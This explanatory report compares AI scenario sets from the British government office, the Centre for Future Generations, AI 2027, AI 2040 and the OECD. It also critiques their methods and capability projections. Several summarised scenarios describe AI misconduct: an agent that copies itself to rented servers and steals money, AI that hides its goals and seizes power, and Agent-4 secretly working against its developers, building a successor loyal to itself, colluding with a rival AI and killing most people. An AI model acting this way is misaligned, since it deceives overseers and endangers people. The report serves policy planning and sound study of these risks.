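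Software can search many more combinations, but someone still has to write its rules. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that generates every outcome it can reach from a starting situation within a set number of events. In one test, six countries could be involved in 32,768 combinations of wars between pairs. Starting from the position in January 2021 and allowing up to five events, the program reached eight outcomes. All three wars that broke out among those countries by January 2026 appeared in its results. The researchers published the program after those wars began, so hindsight may have influenced the rules. In a similar test on shipping, the program reproduced the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal but did not produce the factory stoppages of January 2024.

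### Comparing the two sets

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the finished scenarios using only two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The nine factors were useful for building the set, but two are easier to explain.

| Scenario | What happens | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A shortage of good data holds AI back, and companies turn to smaller, specialised tools | A bright winter: AI becomes cheap, useful and ordinary | Decentralised mayhem: people remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and cyberattacks surge |
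| Big AI | A few American companies sell capable agents that still need supervision | The agent economy: European models offer a real alternative | Silicon blackmail: American companies suspend services in Europe during a dispute over regulation |
| Diplomacy | An AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and steals money, which leads governments to cooperate | Licensed utopia: a treaty allows a few licensed companies to build advanced AI | Unstable pause: alignment research lags, and the two powers begin to loosen their limits |
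| Arms race | The United States and China pour resources into rival national projects | Hot war: China invades Taiwan | Multipolar world: a nuclear stand-off leads to mutual inspection |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research and comes to run whole organisations | The cognitive revolution: people live in abundance but have less control | Loss of control: AI systems that had hidden their goals seize power |

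Both sets include a slowdown, a market dominated by a few American companies, open-weight models that help attackers, and a takeoff in which AI deceives its developers. A government could reasonably start with these four scenarios, since two organisations reached them from different lists of factors. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because both organisations used morphological analysis and consulted some of the same people, and the Centre knew the first British set.

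Only the British set includes mass unemployment while AI is still about as capable as an average person. The Centre's scenarios include job losses, but the largest come after AI has become far more capable. This is partly because the Centre chose to treat unemployment as a consequence of other factors. A labour ministry that used only the Centre's scenarios might conclude that it had until a takeoff to prepare for mass unemployment.

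The Centre's set covers international politics in much more depth. It is the only set with open war between the United States and China and a binding treaty that limits AI development. The British Open Frontier scenario includes conflict in East Asia, but mainly to explain why chips are scarce.

Each set can fill gaps in the other. No British scenario combines very capable AI with low adoption, but the Centre's *Multipolar world* comes close, because governments there restrict commercial AI so heavily that it has little effect on the economy. An official who wants to consider a takeoff that brings prosperity can use *The cognitive revolution*.

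### How many to keep

Abdelwahed and colleagues report that workshops usually produce three to five scenarios. With only two, readers tend to see a good future and a bad one, and they hope for the good one instead of planning for both. Few people can remember how ten scenarios differ, so the Centre for Future Generations set ten as its maximum. Pairing the endings makes them easier to follow because each pair shares most of its story.

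A good test for adding a scenario is whether it would change a decision. A health ministry might plan in exactly the same way for Hot war and Multipolar world, while a defence ministry would need both. The right number of scenarios therefore depends on who is using them, and a large set can serve several departments if each picks the ones that would lead it to act differently. Each department should still include at least one scenario in which its current plan would do badly.

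If planners arrange an odd number of scenarios from slow progress to fast, one falls in the middle, and busy readers may take it as the forecast. In the British set, the middle scenario is Augmented Growth. It has middling capability, an economic boom, stable unemployment and the highest scores for both security and cooperation, so it is an attractive future to plan for.

Augmented Growth also needs a great deal to go right without any new policy from the British government. AI errors have to become very rare, dangerous incidents have to lead to effective safeguards without first causing a disaster, allies have to agree on standards, and enough new jobs have to appear. In 1972, Shell's planners countered the appeal of a comfortable scenario by writing out the "miracles" it required. Officials could do the same for Augmented Growth. They can also read it alongside Transformation Economy, which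 has the same capability score but a much worse outcome for workers. A set of four scenarios, such as a two-by-two matrix, has no single middle scenario, although readers may still settle on whichever one looks most like the present.

Planners who want a short list also drop futures that they consider plausible. The Centre said it left out a scenario in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, both to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because misuse mattered more for policy. But a government deciding whether to restrict such models needs to see what it would lose if they turned out to be safe. The finished set partly makes up for this with "The agent economy", in which open models slightly weaker than the American ones give users a choice and cause no disaster.

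The British office left out a plausible future when it merged two scenarios from 2023. Both had the highest capability score, but AI was unsafe in one (security score 1) and fairly safe in the other (security score 4). The office combined them because they overlapped, and gave the merged scenario, Take-Off, a security score of 1. As a result, AI that outperforms experts always has hidden goals in the 2026 set, so a minister can't use the set to examine what would happen if such AI obeyed its owners and the danger came from the owners.

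Neither set includes a jump that takes only weeks. In the Centre for Future Generations' Take-off, AI doubles the pace of work on new algorithms by mid-2026 and companies release superintelligent agents around the start of 2029, so governments have more than two years to notice and respond. The British Take-Off gives no such timetable. A planner who needs to test emergency powers or a shutdown procedure could keep either story and shorten the last stage to a month. Most of the scenario would stay the same, but a government that had planned to pass new laws during those two years would have to rely on the laws it already had.

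## Writing the scenario as a sequence of events

A combination of factors describes a situation but doesn't explain how it came about. A health minister who reads "very capable AI, low adoption" learns little about what to do or when. To turn the combination into a scenario, a writer has to decide what happens first, who responds, and what each party wants.

Suppose the writer starts in 2027 with an AI system that reads scans as well as most radiologists. In 2028 a hospital uses it without supervision, it misses several tumours, and the patients sue. Insurers then refuse to cover any hospital where a doctor doesn't check every scan. By 2030 the system is much better but saves hardly any staff time. The writer now has a cause for the low adoption, but still has to explain why hospitals in countries with different insurers didn't use the system unsupervised. If those hospitals would have done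 so, the writer has to add patients who travel abroad for cheap scans and a government under pressure to change the law, which the writer couldn't have seen from the combination of high capability and low adoption alone.

### Drafting year by year

The Centre for Future Generations drafted its scenarios one year at a time, because a single year can change the strategic position in AI. Each draft covered the main companies and governments and the factors that mattered most in that scenario. Where a scenario had no powerful open-weight models, the drafters explained why instead of leaving the subject out. The explanation lets readers dispute the reason for an absence they might otherwise miss.

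Several scenarios began in much the same way, so the Centre gave them the same opening until an event set them apart. In both Diplomacy and Arms race, for example, AI gets better at AI research at the same pace until 2027. Then, in Arms race, a state-backed training run causes a leap in progress, while in Diplomacy, a serious incident slows progress. A shared opening saves reading time and draws attention to the event that separates the scenarios.

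The work ran from August 2024 to April 2025. The Centre recruited 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, and sent them a first draft in September. In November it held feedback sessions that combined open discussion with questions for specialists, such as asking biosecurity experts whether advanced AI could help someone develop a biological weapon. Some experts who could not attend sent comments later, and a few who had agreed to take part did not participate fully.

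The Centre excluded anyone who worked directly for an AI company to keep commercial interests out of the scenarios, but this also excluded the people who know most about unreleased systems. After Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released strong open-weight models during the review, the Centre updated an ending of its Take-off scenario to include a wider range of developers. The experts gave no structured feedback on these late changes.

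### A single path in detail

The main alternative to a set of scenarios is one long story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote an early example, *What 2026 looks like*, for a workshop in August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact, and asked what would happen in 2023. He repeated this for each year to 2026 and meant to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but the published story ends in 2026.

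Kokotajlo worked forwards because most writers begin with an ending and arrange events to reach it. Working forwards is difficult because the writer must put something down for every year. At several points Kokotajlo found the next step implausible, could not think of a better one, and moved on. He expected events to depart from the story quickly, but they stayed closer to it than he had expected, although the flood of AI propaganda he described did not clearly arrive.

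The same method produced a much better-known story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Its five writers began with the period up to mid-2025 and worked forwards to an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result in a livelier style.

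In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays close behind. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-4 does research far faster than people can, and its developers find signs that it is secretly working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo about this to the press. Government officials then join OpenBrain's managers on a committee that has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

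In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and that successor becomes a trusted adviser to the American government. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems arrange a peace treaty that serves their own interests, and in 2030 the system that replaces them both kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and people stay in control.

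The scenario branches at a committee decision that two members could have reversed by changing their votes. Herman Kahn wanted scenarios to lay out choices of this kind.

The two endings are not equally well supported. The writers wrote the race ending without a particular outcome in mind, then added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful one. In the story's *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland say the slowdown ending was harder to write because they were steering towards a good result from a bad position. Because its writers knew where it had to finish, it has some of the weakness that Kokotajlo had criticised in 2021. Even this ending is not especially happy. *AI 2040*, a later scenario from the same group, summarises their 2027 predictions as either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

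### The most likely year and the middle estimate

Many readers took the title as a forecast that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the writers added a note correcting this to the front page. When they published the story, 2027 was their most likely single year, but their median estimates, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of arrival, ranged from 2028 to 2035. They had originally mentioned the difference only in a footnote. Alexander's launch post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

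The most likely year for an event can easily be earlier than the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in each of the next few years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because that is when the cumulative probability passes 50 percent.

The forward method widens this gap. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the writers chose the most plausible next step each time, and that as far as Harms knew, none of them expected events to move as fast as in the story. The AI Futures Project explained why in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30 percent chance of happening, a writer who always picks the likelier course leaves out all three. But if the three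 are independent, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one will happen and slow AI down, so the scenario leaves out delays that its own writers expect.

### What detail is good for

Even so, Kokotajlo thinks a full story is worth writing. In an interview about his 2021 story (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*), he said that writing out a future in full can make it seem more plausible, because each step turns out to make sense, or less plausible, because the writer cannot fix the holes in the plot. It can also raise new questions. Kokotajlo had not wondered how chatbots would come to describe themselves and their place in the world until he reached that part of the story.

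Detail also makes disagreements easier to pin down. Two people can argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff while picturing similar events. Someone who rejects a detailed story can name the first step that seems wrong, and *AI 2027* asked critics to do this and write a new branch from there. One reader, Yitzi, wrote a version in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a bet instead. According to the AI Futures Project, Kulveit will pay $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate as the 2021 scenario by April 2028, and will win $100 if it does not.

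Kokotajlo sometimes challenges critics to write a rival scenario. This is a good way to learn what they believe, but a criticism can be correct even if the critic has no alternative, just as an engineer can show that a bridge will fall down without designing another one.

The main objection to writing a single path is its effect on readers. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true, yet a vivid story can feel more convincing than a bare list of possibilities. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) attributes the success of *AI 2027* partly to its combination of compelling fiction and research that looked rigorous. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Many of them probably never compared it with a story in which AI stalls, and a government that read only *AI 2027* would not see how its plans would fare in a stall.

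A government can use both forms. Month-by-month detail is most useful for the sudden path, where the main question is whether anyone has time to act. A path on which AI spreads slowly through hospitals and law firms may need only a few paragraphs for each year.

### The steps that critics reject

The most important dispute about *AI 2027* is over how much AI can speed up research. *AI 2027* estimates that reaching full superintelligence would take people about a century of research without AI's help, but that AI would do that research in roughly a year. Steve Newman replied that this works only if nearly every part of the research speeds up by a similar amount. Suppose AI instantly finishes 90 weeks' worth of a 100-week project, but the other 10 weeks can't be shortened. The project is then only ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes.

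The AI Futures Project endorsed an answer from Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped to write *AI 2040*. Greenblatt argued that once AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, no task remains that only people can do. Greenblatt accepted that experiments would still need computing power, which could be a serious limit. Much better judgement about which experiments to run might make the same computing power more than 100 times as useful, but Greenblatt got that figure by extrapolating from the differences between human researchers to far beyond the human range. The part of Newman's objection that concerns experiments therefore remains unresolved.

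Anton Leicht expected society to slow AI down. He argued that as AI companies gain customers, they use more of their computing power to serve those customers and less for research, and the public starts to object. The AI Futures Project replied that the crucial year would happen mostly behind closed doors, with private demonstrations to keep investors interested. Leicht had anticipated this reply, arguing that investors and governments would want to see successful products before they supported ever larger spending. The AI Futures Project's reply is stronger if the final stage takes one year than if it takes four.

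Harms also doubted that one company would be so clearly ahead. The project answered that during an intelligence explosion even a lead of a few months would become a large gap in ability. A branch later published on its blog, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), tests this point by giving OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind.

The computer model behind the dates drew the harshest criticism. Part of it used a curve on which the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time never exceeds 45 months, so on this curve it takes less than four years for AI to become able to complete tasks of any length. titotal showed that this holds however weak the AI is at the start. When another critic started the model from tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds,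 its most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still in 2026.

The AI Futures Project admitted it built this part of the model in a "quick-and-dirty way" and said nobody should apply it to such starting points. It still thought the curve might fit recent progress, and it had relied more on a second model. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. The criticism weakens the case for the 2027 date, but most of the story could take place a few years later with little change.

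Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted most of the premises of *AI 2027* for the sake of argument but criticized its race ending. In that ending, AI has almost magical powers by 2030, yet the people it threatens hardly use the new technology to defend themselves. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by then, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors that detect disease, which would make biological weapons unlikely to kill almost everyone at once.

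Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that nobody would be left to build these defences. By that stage of the story, every leading AI system is working against people, and each could quietly neglect any project that might stop it. Tom Davidson was more hopeful in the same discussion, arguing that a defender six months behind might still cope because the attacker would also need years to build factories and equipment. Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story, which the writers had kept simple partly to save words. Buterin's objection is therefore strongest if several companies stay close together and at least one of them has an AI system it can trust.

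### Stories that recommend

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a normative scenario. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI companies make all their research public, which helps governments enforce the agreement and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040* calls this Plan A and compares it with four other ways the United States could respond.

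They chose a story because they think most AI policy proposals stop looking workable when somebody tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. They call this test "scenario scrutiny". They suggest that few people apply it to their own proposals because it might reveal uncomfortable problems. Kokotajlo told Axios, for its *First look* (2026), that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience would probably not listen.

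The titles of the two stories can be confusing because their years mean different things. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI, whereas 2040 is when superintelligence would arrive if governments took their advice. *AI 2040* also contains several kinds of claim, which readers need to treat differently.

| What happens in *AI 2040* | Kind of claim | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
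| The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 | Recommendation | The story is no evidence that they will |
| Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 | Assumption that gives the story a timetable | Compare it with separate forecasts |
| Under the agreement, the economy roughly doubles every year | Prediction that applies only if governments follow the plan | Check the economic reasoning behind it |
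| Superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Result of the plan | It is not a forecast of the date |

The plan's predicted consequences are easy to overlook, and some are startling. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), only 8 percent of Americans would do paid work in the mid-2030s under the plan. A labour minister who supported the agreement as a way to slow AI down would still have to prepare for that. If the two governments never reach an agreement, nobody will be able to check these predictions.

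The story also shows that the plan requires two rival governments to agree before superintelligence arrives and AI companies to give up most of their secrets. It doesn't show that the plan would work, because the writers decided how everyone in the story would respond to it. The plan would be more convincing if it survived a story written by someone trying to make it fail.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technology, published two gentler examples in 2025 in *AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. Both are futures that people often mention but rarely work out in detail. In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems that assist people and have little ability to act on their own. Petrini and Erkers use it to explore whether such tools could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. In the d/acc pathway, many separate groups develop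 technology for defence and cooperation, so that progress doesn't depend on a central authority. Buterin was one of the contributors to this pathway.

Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts and revised the reports over several rounds of feedback. They say they do not prescribe one outcome and that the contributors do not necessarily endorse the results. But the institute says it wants to widen the range of futures people consider worth pursuing, so the pathways are closer to recommendations than the British scenarios are. Each pathway is meant to be plausible under particular conditions, and it helps to look for those conditions first. The Tool AI pathway, for example, depends on companies holding back from selling autonomous agents that customers would pay for.

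The institute also worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about important milestones in each pathway, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. Readers can see how likely outside forecasters think some of the steps are.

### Signs of weak writing

In a weak story, some actors never react to what happens. A company doubles its lead and its rivals carry on as before, or a million people lose their jobs and nobody protests. A commenter, Wei Dai, found an example of this in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and is far more capable than the systems that monitor it, so it should know that its developers have caught it. Yet it does nothing while they cut off the memory that its copies share.

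Kokotajlo had considered this problem and left the story as it was. According to the AI Futures Project, he suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might have made its decision where Agent-4 couldn't see. Those explanations are possible, but readers would have had to come up with them on their own. The 2026 branch about competing AI systems changes both this step and the number of rivals.

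Convenient coincidences are another warning sign, particularly when they solve a problem instead of causing one. In *AI 2040*, governments act "only in the nick of time", a year before superintelligence would have arrived. A reader can test such an event by moving it a year or two and checking whether the outcome changes. If the agreement came in 2031, there would be no Plan A, so supporters of the plan have a reason to start negotiating early.

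Institutions can also drop out of a scenario. In *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas in October 2027 and then has little effect on events. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. That may be right, but an assumption this important belongs in the story itself.

A reader, Tóth Csaba, raised a similar problem in a comment on *AI 2040*. If voters are frightened of AI and dislike the companies, an American government might take the companies over, and it already has some of the legal powers to do so. Tóth could not find that possibility among the scenarios *AI 2040* considers, and doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands.

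A writer can find such gaps by listing the organisations that would normally respond to each event, such as courts, regulators, insurers, unions and central banks, and checking what each of them does in the scenario. The story about hospital scans fails this test because the regulator that approves medical devices never appears in it.

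## Putting numbers on each path

A writer who puts numbers on a scenario has to decide how quickly AI improves, which a word like "quickly" leaves open. Numbers also make scenarios easier to compare. The OECD scored AI's abilities in each of the four scenarios for 2030 that it published in February 2026, and projected the length of the tasks that AI could complete.

### Four paths and nine scales

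The four paths differ in how fast the best AI systems improve after 2025.

- **Progress stalls:** The best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They can do tasks that take people hours, but somebody has to give them detailed instructions and check the results.
- **Progress slows:** AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- **Progress continues:** AI handles many professional tasks that take people about a month, provided the work happens entirely on a computer.
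- **Progress accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work, and can revise its own plans when circumstances change.

The OECD paired each path with an earlier technology. Airliners got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Researchers discovered many antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s and far fewer afterwards. Computer chips doubled in power roughly every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing became cheaper at an accelerating rate from 2000 to 2020. Technologies have followed all four patterns, but this doesn't show which one AI will follow. The Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios include one in which progress slows but none in which it stalls.

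To describe the paths in more detail, the OECD used nine scales from 1 to 5, on which 5 means roughly human level.

| Scale | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if progress slows | 2030 if progress continues | 2030 if progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
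| Metacognition (checking its own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence (acting independently in the physical world) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The scores for 2030 are illustrative, and because they are whole numbers, they may not show improvements of less than one level. If progress slows, for example, creativity, memory and vision all improve, but their scores stay the same.

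The four main paths assume that AI's abilities keep improving at their current rates relative to one another. The OECD added two variants of each path in which these relative rates change.

| Path | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Narrow tools: AI gets better at problems such as coding and mathematics, but not at other work | Simple agents: AI gets better at monitoring its own work |
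| Slows | Simple robots: robots cope with changing surroundings | Socially limited AI: AI still struggles with groups of people |
| Continues | Forgetful AI: AI learns little after its training ends | Digital-only AI: robots hardly improve |
| Accelerates | AGI: AI reaches human level on all nine scales | Superintelligence: AI passes human level on every scale except the two physical ones |

The variants can reverse the order of the paths. AI scores 3 on both physical scales in the simple robots variant, where progress has slowed, but only 2 on both in the digital-only variant, where progress continues. A warehouse or care home could therefore have better robots on the slower path.

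The OECD found the evidence "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". It interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 mostly matched the slowing and continuing paths. Some also thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, and some thought a stall was plausible. Progress could stall if larger training runs bring smaller gains and training in reasoning helps with little besides mathematics and coding. But from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and some further gains of this kind are likely.

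The analysis uses evidence up to October 2025, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 have exceeded what the stalled path describes. A stall could still begin later and at a higher level. The OECD gives the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau.

### Four curves from one starting point

The nine scales are too coarse to show how a path develops from year to year, so the OECD also projected time horizons. For software, it started from OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and had a 50 percent time horizon of 217 minutes. Time horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

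If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more, to 434 minutes, and stops there. On the other three paths it keeps doubling, and each doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before:

*Months needed for n doublings = 7(rⁿ − 1)/(r − 1)*

If every doubling takes the same time, *r* is 1 and *n* doublings take 7*n* months. If progress slows, *r* is 1.3, so the first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, or about 43 months in all. By June 2030, 58 months after the start, the horizon has doubled about 4.76 times, growing 27-fold to about 98 hours.

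The OECD doesn't extend any curve past one month, because it assumes that time horizons stop being a useful measure beyond that point. However, it counts a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which includes nights and weekends. Time horizons measure how long people take to do the work, and someone who works 40 hours a week works only about 173 hours a month, so the limit is more than four months of full-time work.

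The difference changes the dates considerably.

| Path | Length of each doubling | Horizon in June 2030 | Passes a working month (173 hours) | Passes the calendar month (730 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 7 months, then no more doublings | 7 hours | Never | Never |
| Slows | 1.3 times the one before | 98 hours | Early 2032 | Early 2038 |
| Continues | Always 7 months | About 1,130 hours | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |
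| Accelerates | 0.9 times the one before | Far past the limit | Early 2028 | Late 2028 |

The working month is the right measure for estimating when AI could do a month of a programmer's work. On the continuing path, AI reaches the working month more than a year before the calendar month.

The accelerating curve has a more basic problem. When *r* is 0.9, *n* doublings take 70(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. That is less than 70 months however large *n* gets, so the horizon doubles infinitely many times before June 2031. The curve reaches about 190 years of full-time work in June 2030 and about 340 years a month later.

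These absurd figures come from assuming that each doubling will always take 10 percent less time than the last. The curve that titotal criticised in *AI 2027* has the same flaw. A planner can reasonably use the accelerating curve for the first few doublings, but the date at which it becomes infinite is not a forecast.

The OECD calls its 10 percent figure "relatively arbitrary" and gives dates for other rates. If each doubling were 30 percent faster than the last, the accelerating scenario, the most dramatic of the four, would arrive in 2027. If each were 3 percent faster, it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration it could still arrive by 2037. All these dates correspond to roughly 20 doublings, a millionfold increase in the horizon. Changing the rate from 30 percent to 3 percent delays the scenario by seven years, and there is little evidence for choosing either.

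### Where the curves start and how fast they rise

Another problem with the starting point is that the OECD's text gives GPT-5 a horizon of 217 minutes, but its table gives 137. The lower figure matches METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which puts GPT-5 at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. The 217 is probably a misreading of "2h17".

The OECD's published results for software also fit the lower figure: 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows and 24 days if it continues. Twice 137 minutes is about four and a half hours, close to the 4-hour result, while twice 217 minutes is more than seven hours. The days are 24 hours long, so 24 days means 576 hours, or over three months of full-time work.

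By coincidence, 217 minutes is now close to the better estimate. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the estimate for GPT-5 to 214 minutes, mainly because METR had enlarged and revised its set of tasks. The choice between 137 and 217 minutes moves the continuing path by less than five months. METR's margin of error matters more, because it runs from 117 to 480 minutes, or about 14 months of progress at the same rate.

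The doubling time has a much larger effect. The average since 2019 is 196 days, and rounding that up to seven months is alone enough to delay when the continuing path passes the calendar month from autumn 2029 to early 2030. METR's doubling times for more recent periods are much shorter.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Date at which steady doubling from 217 minutes passes 730 hours |
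|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Autumn 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | Spring 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Mid-2027 |

With either of the shorter doubling times, steady progress passes the limit before the OECD's accelerating path does. "Progress continues" can therefore mean something faster than "progress accelerates", depending on which past years the writer extrapolates from. A scenario should state both its growth rate and the past period that rate is based on.

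METR found that steady doubling fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also becomes infinite at a fixed date. This is some evidence against using an accelerating curve for those years. But doubling times have been shorter since 2023, so a single steady rate may not describe the whole period well either.

The length of task AI can complete also depends on the success rate required. According to the OECD, GPT-5 could complete tasks of only 26 minutes at an 80 percent success rate. If that horizon also doubles every seven months, it stays about 21 months behind the 50 percent horizon. In June 2030 the continuing path would then reach about 135 hours at 80 percent, compared with 1,130 hours at 50 percent. A software company that can test and discard failed attempts may care about the 50 percent figure, but a tax office that has to get each case right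 needs the 80 percent figure, and probably one for a success rate well above that.

### Growth in training compute

The Centre for Future Generations instead estimated an input to AI, the computing power used in each year's largest training run. It did this for each of its scenarios, starting from 4.6 × 10²⁶ calculations in 2024. It expected growth to slow as developers ran into shortages of electricity, chips and data.

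| Scenario | Initial growth per year | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 times | 0.7 |
| Big AI | 3 times | 0.8 |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 times | 0.85 |
| Arms race | 3.25 times | 0.875 |
| Take-off | 3.5 times | 0.9 |

The scenarios start with fairly similar growth rates, and much of the difference between them comes from the slowdown factors. Suppose the slowdown factor multiplies the growth rate once a year after the first year. In Plateau, yearly growth would fall from 2.5 times to 1.75 and then to about 1.2. In Take-off, it would fall only from 3.5 times to 3.15 and then to about 2.8. Over three years, training compute would grow about fivefold in Plateau and 31-fold in Take-off. Without the slowdown, it would grow about 16-fold and 43-fold.

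Events in the stories then change these trends. The invasion of Taiwan slows the growth of compute in Hot war, and a serious incident does the same in both endings of Diplomacy. In Loss of control, growth speeds up in 2031 and 2032 as AI systems consolidate their power. Because the Centre for Future Generations based its numbers on its stories, the graphs aren't evidence that the stories are plausible. The Centre considers the comparison between scenarios more useful than any single figure.

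It also warns that compute and capability are not directly correlated, and its Plateau scenario shows why. In 2027 a company trains a model with five times more compute than any public model before it. In one of the Centre for Future Generations' two endings, the model is only slightly better than earlier ones and AI shares collapse. In the other, the model works reliably on long tasks and rivals soon copy it. Training compute up to that point would be the same in both endings.

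The Centre for Future Generations cited Epoch AI when it set its upper limit for a training run in 2030 at 10²⁹ calculations, but Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* found that runs twice that size would probably be feasible. The OECD relied on the same research when it judged that training runs could keep growing at their current pace until 2030, so its agreement with the Centre about how far compute can grow is not independent evidence.

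Compute figures are most useful for decisions that depend on compute. An energy ministry, for instance, has to plan for the electricity that training will need. The OECD cites an estimate that one of the largest training runs of 2030 could draw about 6 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts that all data centres in the United States were using. The ministry would prepare very differently for fivefold growth in compute than for 31-fold growth, even after allowing for more efficient chips.

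A regulator whose rules apply above a compute threshold wants to know how many models will cross it. Epoch AI has modelled this using six inputs, including the money spent on the largest training run, and gives conservative, median and aggressive projections. The regulator can use these to estimate how many staff it might need in each case.

### What a single curve leaves out

A measure can become unreliable before it can distinguish the paths. As of May 2026, METR considered its time-horizon measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Starting from 217 minutes, the accelerating curve passes 16 hours in October 2026, the steady curve in November and the slowing curve in January 2027, so the OECD's three rising paths reach that limit within about three months of each other. Until longer tests exist, time horizons could distinguish a stall from continued growth but could hardly distinguish slowing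 progress from accelerating progress.

Longer tests are difficult to build because someone must find out how long the tasks take people. METR's revised set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

The Centre for Future Generations' second measure, AI's score on seven machine-learning research tasks, has a similar problem. A score of 1 matches a strong reference solution, and the best system in 2024 scored 0.75. The score rises by 0.2 to 0.25 a year on the faster paths and by 0.05 to 0.1 on the gradual ones. The Centre expects the test to stop being informative at about 1.7, which its Take-off scenario approaches in 2028. By then, AI in that scenario can do all of its own research, so governments would lose this measure when they most needed to know how fast AI was improving.

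A single curve also hides large differences between kinds of work. The OECD made projections for seven kinds of task. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do four-hour software tasks but only three-minute tasks that involve operating an ordinary computer. An office manager who saw only the software curve would expect far too much help with expenses and scheduling.

Even within software, the test tasks are tidier than most work. METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and compares AI with skilled people who are new to the project. An employee who already knows the code may need much less time. AI also does worse when the work is messy or a person judges the whole result. A horizon of eight hours therefore doesn't mean AI can do everything an employee does in a day.

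The largest omission is what people do with AI. The OECD notes that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow adoption and falling public acceptance, and that businesses would keep finding uses for existing AI during a stall. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose progress stalls when AI can do 20 percent of the work in a typical firm, and 60 percent of firms come to use it fully, so AI does 12 percent of all the work. If progress instead continues until AI can do 40 percent of the work, but only 20 percent of firms use it fully, AI does 8 percent.

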